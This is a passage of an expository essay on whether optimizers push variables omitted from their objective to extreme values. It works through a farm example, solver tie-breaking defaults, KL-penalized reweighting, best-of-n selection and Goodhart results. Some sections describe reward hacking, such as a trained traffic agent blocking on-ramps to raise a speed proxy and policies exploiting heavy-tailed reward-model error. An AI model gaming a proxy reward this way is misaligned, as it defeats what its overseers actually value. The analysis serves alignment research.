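# What happens to variables an optimizer's objective leaves out: indifference versus extremity

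## The claim that ignored variables go to extremes, and the terms needed to test it

Mathematical optimization is the search for the permitted choice that makes one particular quantity as large or as small as possible. Economists, engineers and AI researchers all rely on it, and nearly every problem they write down leaves something out of that quantity. For example, a delivery firm that plans its routes to save fuel has probably not accounted for noise in residential streets, though its routes will still make some. Does the planning leave the noise roughly where it would have been anyway, or push it as high as it can go?

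A much-repeated answer comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k < n of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, they may dislike the solution very much. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for and regret it.

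Russell (2022) wrote in *If We Succeed* that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. The machine need not be conscious. An incomplete specification leaves some variables out of the objective. A small omission may be a small problem if those variables mostly stay where they are, but a very large one if they mostly go to extremes.

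Readers disagree about how obvious the sentence is. One forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, calls its truth "not immediately obvious", while a commenter on another, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, treats it as a straightforward claim from optimization theory. The poster replied that they had skimmed Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* and not found it. Textbooks do supply the vocabulary, and much of the disagreement starts with those terms.

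### The parts of an optimization problem

An invented example helps keep the terms distinct. A farm manager has W units of water for the season and wants as much crop revenue as possible. Irrigating with x units earns 120x − x². The first 10 units earn 1,100, the next 10 earn 900, and the 10 after that earn 700. Revenue rises with water over this range, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

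The manager also chooses y, the amount of water released to a wetland, and z, the shade of paint on the pump house, from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The wetland's water comes from the same supply, so x + y ≤ W. Neither the wetland nor the paint earns revenue.

The *objective* is the quantity an optimizer tries to make as large as possible, here 120x − x². Boyd and Vandenberghe instead write their problems as minimizing a cost, but as the encyclopedia entry *Programming, Linear and Nonlinear* points out, maximizing F is the same task as minimizing −F.

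A *constraint* is a condition that every permitted choice must meet. The water budget x + y ≤ W is one, and so is the requirement that neither amount of water be negative.

The *feasible set* contains all the choices that meet every constraint. On the farm, the permitted pairs of x and y fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (W, 0) and (0, W). Any permitted division of the water can go with any shade of paint, so the full feasible set is a prism of height 1 with this triangle as its base. The manager wants to find the point in the prism where revenue is highest. More than one point may reach that maximum, and the *tie set* is the set of all feasible choices that share the best value.

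An *omitted variable* is one that does not appear in the objective, whether or not it appears in a constraint. Both y and z are omitted variables. In Russell's notation, the farm has n = 3 and k = 1, so it is a very small instance of the kind of system he described.

Omissions like these also happen by accident. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in optimization models written by AI language models, lists a dropped objective term among the standard mistakes. For example, a program meant to minimize f₁(x) + f₂(x) minimizes only f₁(x). The paper illustrates this with a workforce plan that omits the cost of firing people. Layoffs then add nothing to the objective, so the plan may call for repeatedly firing and rehiring workers to adjust capacity. In the paper's terms, the solver "overuses" whatever the objective assigns no cost.

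In that example, the objective omits layoffs, but the rest of the model includes them because they change how much work the firm can do. In this respect, they are more like the wetland's water than the paint. Overuse means more layoffs than a full accounting would justify, which is a weaker claim than as many layoffs as possible.

### What "unconstrained" could mean

Russell's sentence is ambiguous mainly because of the word "unconstrained." His "remaining" variables are already the ones outside the objective, so "unconstrained" could either repeat this or add a further condition.

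If "unconstrained" only means that a variable is absent from the objective, then y and z are both unconstrained, because nothing in the quantity being maximized holds either of them to a particular value.

Or it could mean free of any limit. This is the closest to textbook usage, although textbooks apply the word to whole problems and not to single variables. For Boyd and Vandenberghe a problem is unconstrained if it has no explicit constraints, and for *Programming, Linear and Nonlinear* it is unconstrained if the feasible set is the entire space. (Even then some limits can hide inside the objective. A formula that takes the logarithm of b − x only makes sense where x is less than b, and Boyd and Vandenberghe still count such a problem as unconstrained.)

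We can infer very little about where a variable will go from its being unconstrained in this sense. Two of their one-variable examples have no explicit constraint. Minimizing x log x over positive x gives x = 1/e, about 0.37, while x³ − 3x has no minimum, because it keeps falling as x becomes more negative. Both variables are in the objective, so neither is the kind Russell had in mind. In the farm example, x, y and z all have limits, so none of them is unconstrained in this sense. A variable with no limits would have no endpoint to reach, so "extreme" would have to mean something vaguer, such as "enormous".

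"Unconstrained" could, finally, mean absent from both the objective and the constraints. The paint's shade fits this meaning if we ignore its range of 0 to 1, which limits the shade without linking it to any other variable. The wetland's water does not fit, because y appears in the water budget.

Whether Russell was right depends heavily on which of these he meant. If the objective f(x₁, …, xₙ) depends on only the first k variables, then changing any of the other n − k while holding the first k fixed leaves f unchanged. The first half of his sentence establishes only this. By itself, that is a reason to expect no push in any direction, so any push must come from something else.

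If "unconstrained" means absent from both the objective and the constraints, it is hard to see what in the optimization problem could push the variable to an extreme. If it means absent only from the objective, a constraint could do so by making the omitted variable compete with an included one, as a shared budget does. So the claim could be true of the wetland and false of the paint, even though "unconstrained" is used for both.

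A constraint by itself doesn't give an optimizer a reason to move a variable either; there must also be a non-constant objective. Boyd and Vandenberghe treat the task of finding any feasible point as an optimization problem whose objective is the constant 0. This is Russell's set-up with k = 0, where the objective omits every variable, however tightly the constraints link them. Every feasible point is then optimal. The constraints may leave few choices, but nothing in the problem favours extreme values over intermediate ones.

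The word "often" makes the sentence a claim about frequency, but the sentence doesn't specify which set of problems to count over. A single worked case, such as the farm, can neither refute nor establish such a claim. It can show which features of a problem produce an extreme value, and one can then check how common those features are.

### Indifferent, arbitrary, extreme, harmful

Four claims are easy to conflate, but each needs its own support: the optimizer is indifferent to a variable, the variable could end up anywhere, it will end up at an extreme, and it will end up somewhere terrible.

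An optimizer is *indifferent* to a variable when every value of that variable serves the objective equally well. The exact test is to fix the variable at each possible value in turn, optimize everything else within the constraints, and compare the best results. If they are all the same, the optimizer is indifferent. Optimizing over some variables first, which leaves a function of the others, is one of the standard techniques in Boyd and Vandenberghe.

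The paint is easy to check because the highest attainable revenue is the same whether the pump house is white or black. The wetland takes more work. With y fixed, the manager can choose any x from 0 to W − y, so we need to check whether the largest value of 120x − x² over that range changes as y changes. The revenue formula alone can't settle this, because y is absent from the formula but appears in the limit on x. A variable can therefore be "omitted" without being "indifferent".

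The value of a variable is *arbitrary* when the objective does not fix it. More than one value survives in the tie set, and something else has to pick between them: a starting value, say, or a tie-breaking rule, or chance. Indifference very nearly implies this, but not quite. Suppose a local planning rule required every pump house to have shade 0.3. Revenue would have been just as high at any other shade, so the manager is as indifferent as before, yet there is nothing left to pick. (The reverse inference is shakier still. If very dark paint overheated the pump and cost some of the crop, the manager would not be indifferent to the shade, but everything from white to mid-grey might still tie for best.)

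Whether a value is *extreme* depends on the scale used. On a logarithmic scale, for example, a wetland with no water is infinitely far from one with a little. Here, *extreme* means at or near the edge of the feasible range, which runs from 0 to W for y and from 0 to 1 for z. An arbitrary value need not be near an edge. The manager might use a tin of shade 0.4 from the shed. Even if the manager drew the shade uniformly at random from 0 to 1, it would land within 0.05 of either end only 10% of the time. To show that an arbitrary value will be extreme, one needs a reason why the selection process would tend to produce values near the edges.

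*Harmful* differs from the other three terms because it depends on what people value, which the objective may well leave out. Nothing in the optimization problem determines whether an outcome is harmful. A jet-black pump house is at one extreme of the paint range but apparently hurts nobody. Some extremes are welcome, such as zero diesel leaking from the farm's tank, which is the bottom of the range. Russell rightly keeps harm separate from extremity, saying only that the outcome "may" be bad if people care about the variable. A variable can also cause harm without reaching an extreme. As the workforce plan suggests, a firm can do plenty of damage by firing and rehiring some of its staff every season without ever dismissing all of them.

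We can't yet conclude much about y and z from their absence from the revenue formula. The manager will choose x, y and z with revenue as the only guide. We still need to work out whether the wetland gets nothing, all the water or an amount in between, whether the answer changes with the size of W, and what, if anything, decides the colour of the pump house.

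## A variable in neither the objective nor the constraints: what fixes its value

The paint is a simpler case than the wetland, the farm's other omitted variable. It has no link to revenue or the water budget, so changing it doesn't affect how well the optimizer can do on its objective. Such a variable is called *uncoupled*. A short proof shows that no value of an uncoupled variable is better than another under the objective.

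### Why every value ties for best

Call the uncoupled variable b and everything else a. On the farm, a is the pair (x, y) and b is the shade z. Let A be the set of permitted values of a, and B the set of permitted values of b. The result needs two assumptions:

- The feasible set is the product A × B, which means that any a in A can go with any b in B.
- The objective f depends only on a.

It follows that

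tie set = (the maximizers of f on A) × B.

In other words, a choice is optimal exactly when its a-part is the best available, whatever its b-part.

To prove this, first take any a* that maximizes f on A, and any b in B. The pair (a*, b) is feasible because the feasible set is a product. Every other feasible pair has an a-part somewhere in A, so it can't score higher than f(a*). Hence (a*, b) is optimal. Now take a feasible pair (a, b) whose a-part does not maximize f on A. Some a′ in A scores higher, and (a′, b) is feasible, again because of the product form. So (a, b) is not optimal, which completes the proof. (If f has no maximum on A, the tie set is empty and there is nothing to choose between.)

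On the farm, each best division of the water therefore remains best whether the paint is white, black or any shade in between. In the prism of feasible choices, the tie set includes a vertical line from floor to ceiling above each best point of the triangle.

Faster computers and longer searches can help the manager earn more, but they never rule out a shade of paint. The choices that earn at least some amount t are (the water divisions that earn at least t) × [0, 1]. As t rises, fewer water divisions qualify, perhaps only one in the end, but the full range of shades remains. If a more capable optimizer discovered that dark paint overheats the pump, revenue would have depended on the shade all along, and the second assumption would have been false.

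Without the product form, the conclusion can fail even though b is missing from the objective. Suppose the feasible pairs (a, b) fill the disc a² + b² ≤ 1 and the objective is to maximize a. The only optimum is a = 1, which forces b to be 0. Every other value of b between −1 and 1 is feasible with some a, but not with a = 1.

The second assumption has to hold exactly. Suppose black paint costs 0.01 more than white, with greys in proportion, so the manager now maximizes 120x − x² − 0.01z. White becomes the only optimal shade, and would be even if the cost were a million times smaller. Optimization power does matter here, because a manager content to come within 0.01 of the maximum could still use any shade, while one who insisted on the exact maximum would have to use white. So it is risky to treat a variable with a tiny effect on the objective as one with no effect, particularly if the optimizer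 is very precise.

### Starting values, decay, noise and tie-breaking

Any actual plan for the farm still has to contain one shade. What picks it depends on how the optimizer works.

Gradient methods start from a guess and improve it in small steps. At each step they change every variable in proportion to how fast the objective responds to it:

new z = old z + η × ∂f/∂z,

where η is the step size. Revenue doesn't respond to the paint at all, so ∂f/∂z is 0 and the new z equals the old one. If the guess was 0.4, the shade is still 0.4 after a million steps.

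The same holds for some more elaborate versions. Adam, a gradient method widely used to train neural networks, divides an average of recent gradients by a measure of their recent size. It adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so a gradient that is always zero still produces no step. Enforcing the constraints doesn't change the paint either. If a step overshoots the water budget, a common remedy is to move to the nearest feasible point. If the feasible set is a product set, that point has a different x or y but the same z.

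Many people who train neural networks also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every variable by a small fraction at each step. With no gradient to oppose it, the rule for the paint becomes

new z = (1 − ηλ) × old z,

where λ sets the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.001, a shade of 0.4 falls to 0.2 in about 700 steps and to less than 0.003 in 5,000. The pump house ends up practically white, which is an end of the range, without any link between paint and revenue. But this depends on how the manager numbered the shades. Had white been −1 and black 1, the same decay would have led to 0, which would now be mid-grey. (For plain gradient methods, weight decay is equivalent to subtracting λz²/2 from the objective. One could therefore say that the method does have a preference about z, though it comes from the decay term and not from revenue.)

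Noise makes the shade wander. Suppose each step adds a random nudge to z, as likely to darken it as to lighten it, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The typical distance from the starting shade grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 0.1 after 100 steps. If the ends of the range reflect the shade back inward, then after about 10,000 steps it is almost equally likely to be anywhere between white and black, and the starting value hardly matters. At that point the chance of being within 0.05 of either end is the same 10% as for a uniform random draw. (This assumes equally large nudges everywhere. A shade that moves less in one part of the range will spend longer there.)

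On a farm with 100 uncoupled variables wandering independently like this, about ten would be near an end of their range at any given time. Someone looking for an ignored variable with an extreme value would almost certainly find one. That is not evidence that optimization pushes ignored variables toward extremes, since drawing all 100 values at random would produce about as many extreme values.

Some of the noise in an algorithm doesn't move an uncoupled variable. For example, neural network training usually estimates gradients from small random samples of the data. If a variable has no effect on the network's error for any example, its gradient is zero in every sample, so it stays where it started unless the algorithm adds noise to it directly. Sampling noise moves an uncoupled variable only if the variable affects the error on individual examples and those effects cancel out on average.

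The remaining possibility is a fixed tie-breaking rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses one in its mathematical model of an agent that maximizes a proxy, an objective used in place of what people actually value. Because several policies might tie for the highest expected proxy reward, the paper numbers all possible distributions over outcomes and has the agent choose the optimal one with the lowest number. If several policies lead to that distribution, the agent takes the lowest-numbered policy.

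Their model works with any numbering, but the numbering can determine what the agent does. The manager could likewise break ties by taking the first suitable colour on a paint chart. He or she would choose white from a chart ordered from light to dark, but might well choose black from an alphabetical one. Neither choice would be evidence about the value of the crop.

(Algorithms that draw many candidates and keep the best are a separate case, because shade and revenue may happen to be correlated among the candidates.)

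### How a solver can return an extreme value

Tie-breaking occurs in practice in linear programming, where the objective and all the constraints are linear. The farm would fit this form if we replaced its smooth revenue curve with revenue of 110 a unit for the first 10 units of water, 90 for the next 10 and 70 for the 10 after that.

HiGHS, a free solver developed at the University of Edinburgh, handles problems of the form

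minimize cᵀx subject to L ≤ Ax ≤ U and l ≤ x ≤ u.

Here x is the list of all variables. Each variable has an objective coefficient in c, a column in the matrix A that gives how much it contributes to each constraint, and lower and upper bounds in l and u. The paint has an objective coefficient of 0, a column of zeros, and bounds of 0 and 1. It is the uncoupled variable from the product result, written in the solver's notation.

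Solvers usually simplify a problem in a stage called presolve, before the main algorithm starts. Presolve can fix the value of a variable with an empty column immediately, since the variable affects no constraint. If the variable has a nonzero objective coefficient, its best value is the bound that gives the better objective value. If the coefficient is zero, the solver's programmers have to choose a value, and different teams have chosen differently.

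The solver HiGHS sets a variable that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints to 0 if its range includes 0, and otherwise to the bound nearest 0 (Hall, Galabova and colleagues, *presolve/Presolve.cpp*, 2021). The 2021 code of Google's solver Glop uses the upper bound if it is finite, then the lower bound if that is finite, and otherwise 0. A comment in that code reads "Any feasible value will do". The 2013 version of IBM's *CoinPresolveEmpty.cpp* (2002), part of the open-source COIN-OR collection, tries the lower bound first, then the upper, then 0. The solver SCIP fixes a variable at the feasible value closest to 0 if its objective coefficient is zero and SCIP may round it both up and down (Achterberg, *prop_dualfix.h File Reference*).

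The table applies these rules to the pump house under three ways of numbering the same shades.

| Rule | White = 0, black = 1 | White = −1, black = 1 | Black = 0, white = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues (HiGHS) | White | Mid-grey | Black |
| Google (Glop) | Black | Black | White |
| IBM (COIN-OR) | White | White | Black |
| Achterberg (SCIP) | White | Mid-grey | Black |

With the farm's original numbering, all four rules choose an extreme shade, although paint appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. Someone who saw only the resulting plans could easily conclude that maximizing revenue pushes the shade to an extreme.

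Two checks show why that would be a mistake. Changing the solver while keeping the objective can change the shade from white to black. Reversing the objective while keeping the solver, so that the manager tries to earn as little as possible, leaves the shade black. Glop's rule still sets it to black because the shade's coefficient in the objective is zero in both problems. If revenue were pushing the shade towards black, reversing the objective should have removed or reversed that push.

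Even without presolve, the simplex method, a standard method for linear programs, always puts the paint at an end of its range. It looks for solutions at the corners of the feasible set, and every corner of the farm's prism is on the floor or the ceiling, where the paint is white or black. The algebra gives the same result. According to *what's the meaning of "(super-basic)" in VBasis?*, an answer on Gurobi's support forum, simplex divides variables into basic and non-basic ones. It finds the basic ones by solving a system of linear equations and always sets each non-basic one to one of its bounds. Lecture notes from Carleton University add that the columns of the basic variables must be linearly independent, so none of them can be a combination of the others. The paint's column is all zeros, which is zero times any other column, so the paint can never be basic and simplex has to leave it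 at a bound.

Russell's sentence about ignored variables going to extremes is true of the paint if the solver uses simplex. Interior-point methods, the main alternative, approach the solution through the inside of the feasible set, and Gurobi notes that they don't end up at a corner. A typical version keeps away from the bounds by adding a penalty proportional to −log z − log(1 − z), which it gradually weakens. Revenue doesn't depend on z, so only the penalty affects the paint. The penalty is smallest at z = 0.5, so the method draws the shade towards mid-grey, however weak the penalty becomes.

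HiGHS's *Solvers* describes three main techniques for linear programs, and HiGHS picks one unless the user overrides it. GAMS, a modelling system that can call HiGHS, gives an example options file that selects an interior-point solver and switches off "crossover", the final step that moves an interior solution to a corner. If presolve hasn't already set the paint's shade, those two settings could determine whether the plan has an extreme shade or a middling one.

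The programmers had reasons for their rules. A comment in the code from IBM reads "Try to make it nonbasic at bound", which suits the simplex method because it normally keeps nonbasic variables at their bounds. But this reason concerns how the software works, and it would apply equally whether the model described a farm, an airline or a refinery.

### Arbitrary, random or left as it was

The black that Glop returns is arbitrary but not random. Revenue doesn't determine the shade, yet the same code run on the same problem returns black every time. An arbitrary value is random only if a random process set it, and that process may run only once. If a program draws the starting shade at random and then uses a gradient method without noise, the shade varies randomly between runs but stays constant within each one.

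The solver's arbitrary choice can also differ from the variable's current value. The pump house may have been shade 0.4 for twenty years, but the linear program contains only the permitted range, 0 to 1, and not the present colour. When Glop's rule sets z to 1, the plan calls for a repaint. A gradient method keeps the present colour only if someone enters 0.4 as the starting value.

Outside the computer, though, the pump house is much more likely to keep its current colour than to change. A solver sets z directly, but the manager changes the farm through actions such as opening valves, hiring people and buying things, and the colour stays the same unless one of those actions includes repainting. Repainting also takes labour and money. If the manager counts even a tiny cost for each change of shade, 0.4 becomes the only optimal value instead of one of many, just as a 0.01 surcharge on black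 made white the only optimal shade.

An agent can therefore act randomly and still leave most things unchanged. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot with a randomly initialized, untrained neural network controlling its joints. They expect it to fall over and lie there. Its movements are random, but a painting on the far wall would almost certainly stay where it was. A robot would have to be far more capable to move everything in the room to randomly chosen positions.

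"Left as it was" needs care with variables that change on their own. Paint fades in the sun, so a pump house that nobody touches will eventually be lighter than it is today. For such variables, the natural comparison is with what would have happened anyway.

Some variables have no present value. If the manager's plan includes a second pump house, the new building will have no earlier colour to keep, so somebody will have to pick one or accept whatever the supplier sends.

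## Selecting from a starting distribution: how correlation moves an ignored variable

The farm manager could ask a consultant for a thousand drafts and use the one with the highest revenue, instead of computing one plan. Nobody decides the shade of the pump house, because it comes with the winning draft. But if the consultant's best planner happens to like dark paint, choosing by revenue will tend to favor dark paint too.

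Many AI methods similarly begin with a probability distribution over possible outputs, usually that of an existing model, and shift probability towards outputs with a high *reward*, the usual name for the objective in this field.

### Reweighting by reward

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an idealized version called the Boltzmann optimizer. It takes a starting distribution p over states x, a target function g and a number k, the "optimizing power", and returns

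Ω(x) = p(x) · exp(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y) · exp(k·g(y)),

where the sum runs over all states y. With k = 0 this is just p. With k = 1, a state that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7, and with k = 10 by a factor of about 22,000. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The same formula comes up in the training of language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers fit a reward function r to people's judgements and then train the model to score well on it. Because the fitted reward is imperfect, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, and look for the distribution π that maximizes

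E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

E[r] is the average reward under π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs drawn from π, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The solution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is largest when the divergence is zero, which requires π = π*.

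So the penalized optimum is a Boltzmann optimizer with k = 1/β, and weakening the penalty is the same as raising the optimizing power. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and the language-model literature "largely rediscovered" it.

### Why the ignored feature keeps its conditional distribution

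Now split each output into two parts: a, which the reward depends on, and b, which it does not. The formula becomes

π*(a, b) = π₀(a, b) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

To get the probability of a alone, add up over all values of b. The exponential doesn't contain b, so it comes out of the sum:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the exponential and Z, and leaves

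π*(b | a) = π₀(b | a).

Among outputs with any particular a, the ignored feature has exactly the distribution it started with, whatever the value of β. Optimization changes how often each a occurs, and b changes only as a consequence:

π*(b) = Σ π*(a) · π₀(b | a), summing over a.

If a and b are independent under π₀, then π₀(b|a) = π₀(b) for every a, and the distribution of b doesn't change. Otherwise, the mean of b moves by the covariance under π₀ between b and the weight exp(r(a)/β)/Z.

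Suppose 20% of the consultant's drafts have high revenue, and 60% of those have a dark pump house, compared with 50% of the low-revenue drafts. Overall, 52% are dark. Suppose also that a high-revenue draft gets one more point of reward than a low-revenue draft. With β = 1, high-revenue drafts make up 40% of the reweighted distribution, and 54% of all its pump houses are dark. With β = 0.2, the figures are 97% and just under 60%. Further optimization can't raise the share of dark pump houses past 60%, because that is the share among the high-revenue drafts.

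All the best drafts tie on revenue, as the product-set result implies, and here the starting distribution acts as a tie-breaking rule. It also limits the possible results. If no draft had a jet-black pump house, reweighting can't produce one, since zero times any weight is zero.

The paint is still an uncoupled variable, because the manager could repaint the winning draft's pump house without losing any revenue. Correlation among the drafts is enough to shift the shade, and unlike a shift caused by solver defaults, this one comes from the objective. If the manager selected for the lowest revenue, the share of dark pump houses would fall towards 50% instead of rising towards 60%.

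The argument also works for weights other than the exponential. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) writes a family of selection methods as π₀(x) multiplied by a weight that increases with the reward. Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, for instance, makes the weight roughly linear in the reward. Any weight that depends only on a cancels in the same way, so the choice of penalty affects how far a moves but not the distribution of b given a.

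### Best of n with two correlated variables

The manager's thousand drafts are an example of *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A gentler version, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ), and becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ goes to zero. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distribution of soft best-of-n outputs approaches the one given by the Boltzmann formula as n grows, with the KL divergence between them shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

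To see how large the shift in b can be, let a and b both be standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be ρ. We can then write

b = ρ·a + √(1 − ρ²) · e,

where e is another standard normal variable, independent of a. Choosing the sample with the highest a tells us nothing about e, which still averages 0. The mean of b in the chosen sample is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of a. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states the general rule and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

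The expected maximum has no exact formula. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069·ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.24 for n = 1,000. The table combines that figure with values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| Samples, n | Expected maximum of a | Mean of b, ρ = 0 | Mean of b, ρ = 0.3 | Mean of b, ρ = 0.9 |
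|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 0.97 | 2.92 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 0 | 1.93 | 5.80 |

With ρ = 0.3 and a thousand samples, the rewarded variable reaches a value that fewer than one sample in a thousand would normally exceed. The ignored one moves by about one standard deviation, to a value that one sample in six exceeds anyway. It also stays almost as spread out as before, with a standard deviation of about 0.96. Roughly one time in six the chosen sample has a below-average b, and it has a b above 3 less than 2% of the time. (That is still more than ten times the original rate, so someone worried about rare disasters shouldn't dismiss a moderate correlation.)

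A normal variable is unbounded, so with any ρ above 0 the mean of b would keep rising without limit as n grew, but extremely slowly. The expected maximum is at most √(2·ln n), so raising the mean of b to 3 would take over 10²¹ samples at ρ = 0.3, while a thousand would almost be enough at ρ = 0.9.

The penalized optimum follows the same pattern. If the reward is a itself, multiplying the normal distribution by exp(a/β) moves the mean of a to 1/β and the mean of b to ρ/β. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* predicts the change in a trait that breeders don't select for by multiplying the change in the selected trait by the genetic correlation between the two.

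### Value plus heavy-tailed error

So far the reward has left b out completely. A reward can also include the thing people care about but add error to it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case using a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

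One of their theorems treats optimization as keeping only the cases where U is at least some threshold t, and then raising t. It assumes that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. Roughly, when the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, one of the draws is almost always responsible for it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

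Under these conditions, the average of V among the selected cases returns to its starting average as t goes to infinity.

For example, suppose the score is V + X, where V is standard normal and X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1. To reach a threshold of 20, a case with V = 0 needs an X above 20, and a case with V = 1 needs an X above 19. X is only 17% more likely to exceed 19 than 20, so a high score is weak evidence of a high V. The selected cases have an average V of about 0.15. At a threshold of 200, one unit of V matters even less, and the average is about 0.015. If X were also standard normal, V and X would contribute equally by symmetry, and the average V at a threshold of 20 would be about 10.

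The proxy here includes V with the same weight as the error, but the error dominates. In the limit, V behaves like an ignored variable with zero correlation, and its average is the same as it would have been without any optimization. People lose the gain they were hoping for, which may be harmful, but the error goes to an extreme and V doesn't.

The same paper shows that a KL penalty doesn't necessarily help. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. (A *policy* is the distribution a trained system acts from.) For example, if rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³, raising the probability of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. The other 99.999% of outputs are distributed as before, so average value hardly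 changes. There is also no Boltzmann solution for such rewards, because Z is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues don't think training inevitably leads to this. Low-divergence policies are one kind of high-scoring policy among others, and which kind emerges depends on how training proceeds.

If the error X is light-tailed and independent of V, the factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so V ends up with the same distribution it would have had without the error. The paper also tested two open reward models for heavy tails on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails.

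Independence is harder to defend, as the paper acknowledges. In its counterexample V is standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Yet very high scores almost always come from the noisy middle, so strong selection can't deliver a high V. (The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0. Within the middle range, though, a high score is increasingly likely to come with a V near 1, which makes the limit 1.)

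*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. In one of its examples, value can't be negative and starts with an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed. As selection gets stronger, average value falls to 0.

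This time value does go to an extreme, because the example assumes that the largest errors occur where value is smallest. Selecting for error then selects against value, much as best-of-n would push b down if ρ were negative. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of value doesn't have this effect.

A different penalty can also prevent the runaway reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare outputs common. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence allows only a finite gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, and that the gain from best-of-n is bounded too. Ordinary reward models appeared light-tailed on typical prompts, so to test this on a small language model they had to make the tails heavy by raising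 rewards to powers as high as 10.

### Leaving the starting distribution

The conditional result holds for methods that reweight a starting distribution, but many optimizers work differently. Cross and colleagues' general definition of an optimizer also covers one that, at any power above zero, puts all its probability on a single best state. If several states tie for best, the chosen one could have any value of b found among them, however rare that value was in the starting distribution.

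Trained agents can also find behaviour that is very rare in the starting distribution. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy reward was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. Under a policy modelled on human driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. An agent trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left cars stuck on the ramps. Its true reward was about 25 times as bad as that of the human-like policy. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the original correlation gave very little information about what would happen if cars did.

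The researchers then added penalties for departing from the human-like policy, and the best penalty roughly halved commute times compared with that policy. In a simulator of insulin dosing, the result depended on what the penalty measured. Penalizing unusual actions failed to improve on the starting policy, because slightly smaller doses look ordinary one at a time but can together cause dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing unusual combinations of states and actions cut the loss by about a third.

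Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't assume normal distributions. With gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from that policy. For the best of 1,000 samples with ρ = 0.3, χ² is about 499 and the right-hand side is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The shift of 0.97 in the table relied on the two variables being jointly normal, which ensures that the correlation means the same thing among the top samples as among ordinary ones. A correlation measured on typical outputs can't establish that by itself.

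The result also fails if the reward depends on b after all. The exponential then no longer cancels, and

π*(b | a) ∝ π₀(b | a) · exp(r(a, b)/β).

If the manager's reward includes the earlier surcharge of 0.01 on black paint, reweighting multiplies the odds of white over black by exp(0.01/β). At β = 1 this factor is about 1.01, a difference too small to notice in the drafts. At β = 0.001 it is about 22,000, and almost no black pump houses remain.

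## A shared resource: how scarcity drives an ignored variable to its limit

The farm's wetland and its crops share one water supply, so water the manager releases to the wetland can't also go on the fields. The paint on the pump house doesn't compete for resources with anything that earns money. In a dry year, competition with the crops is enough to leave the wetland with no water.

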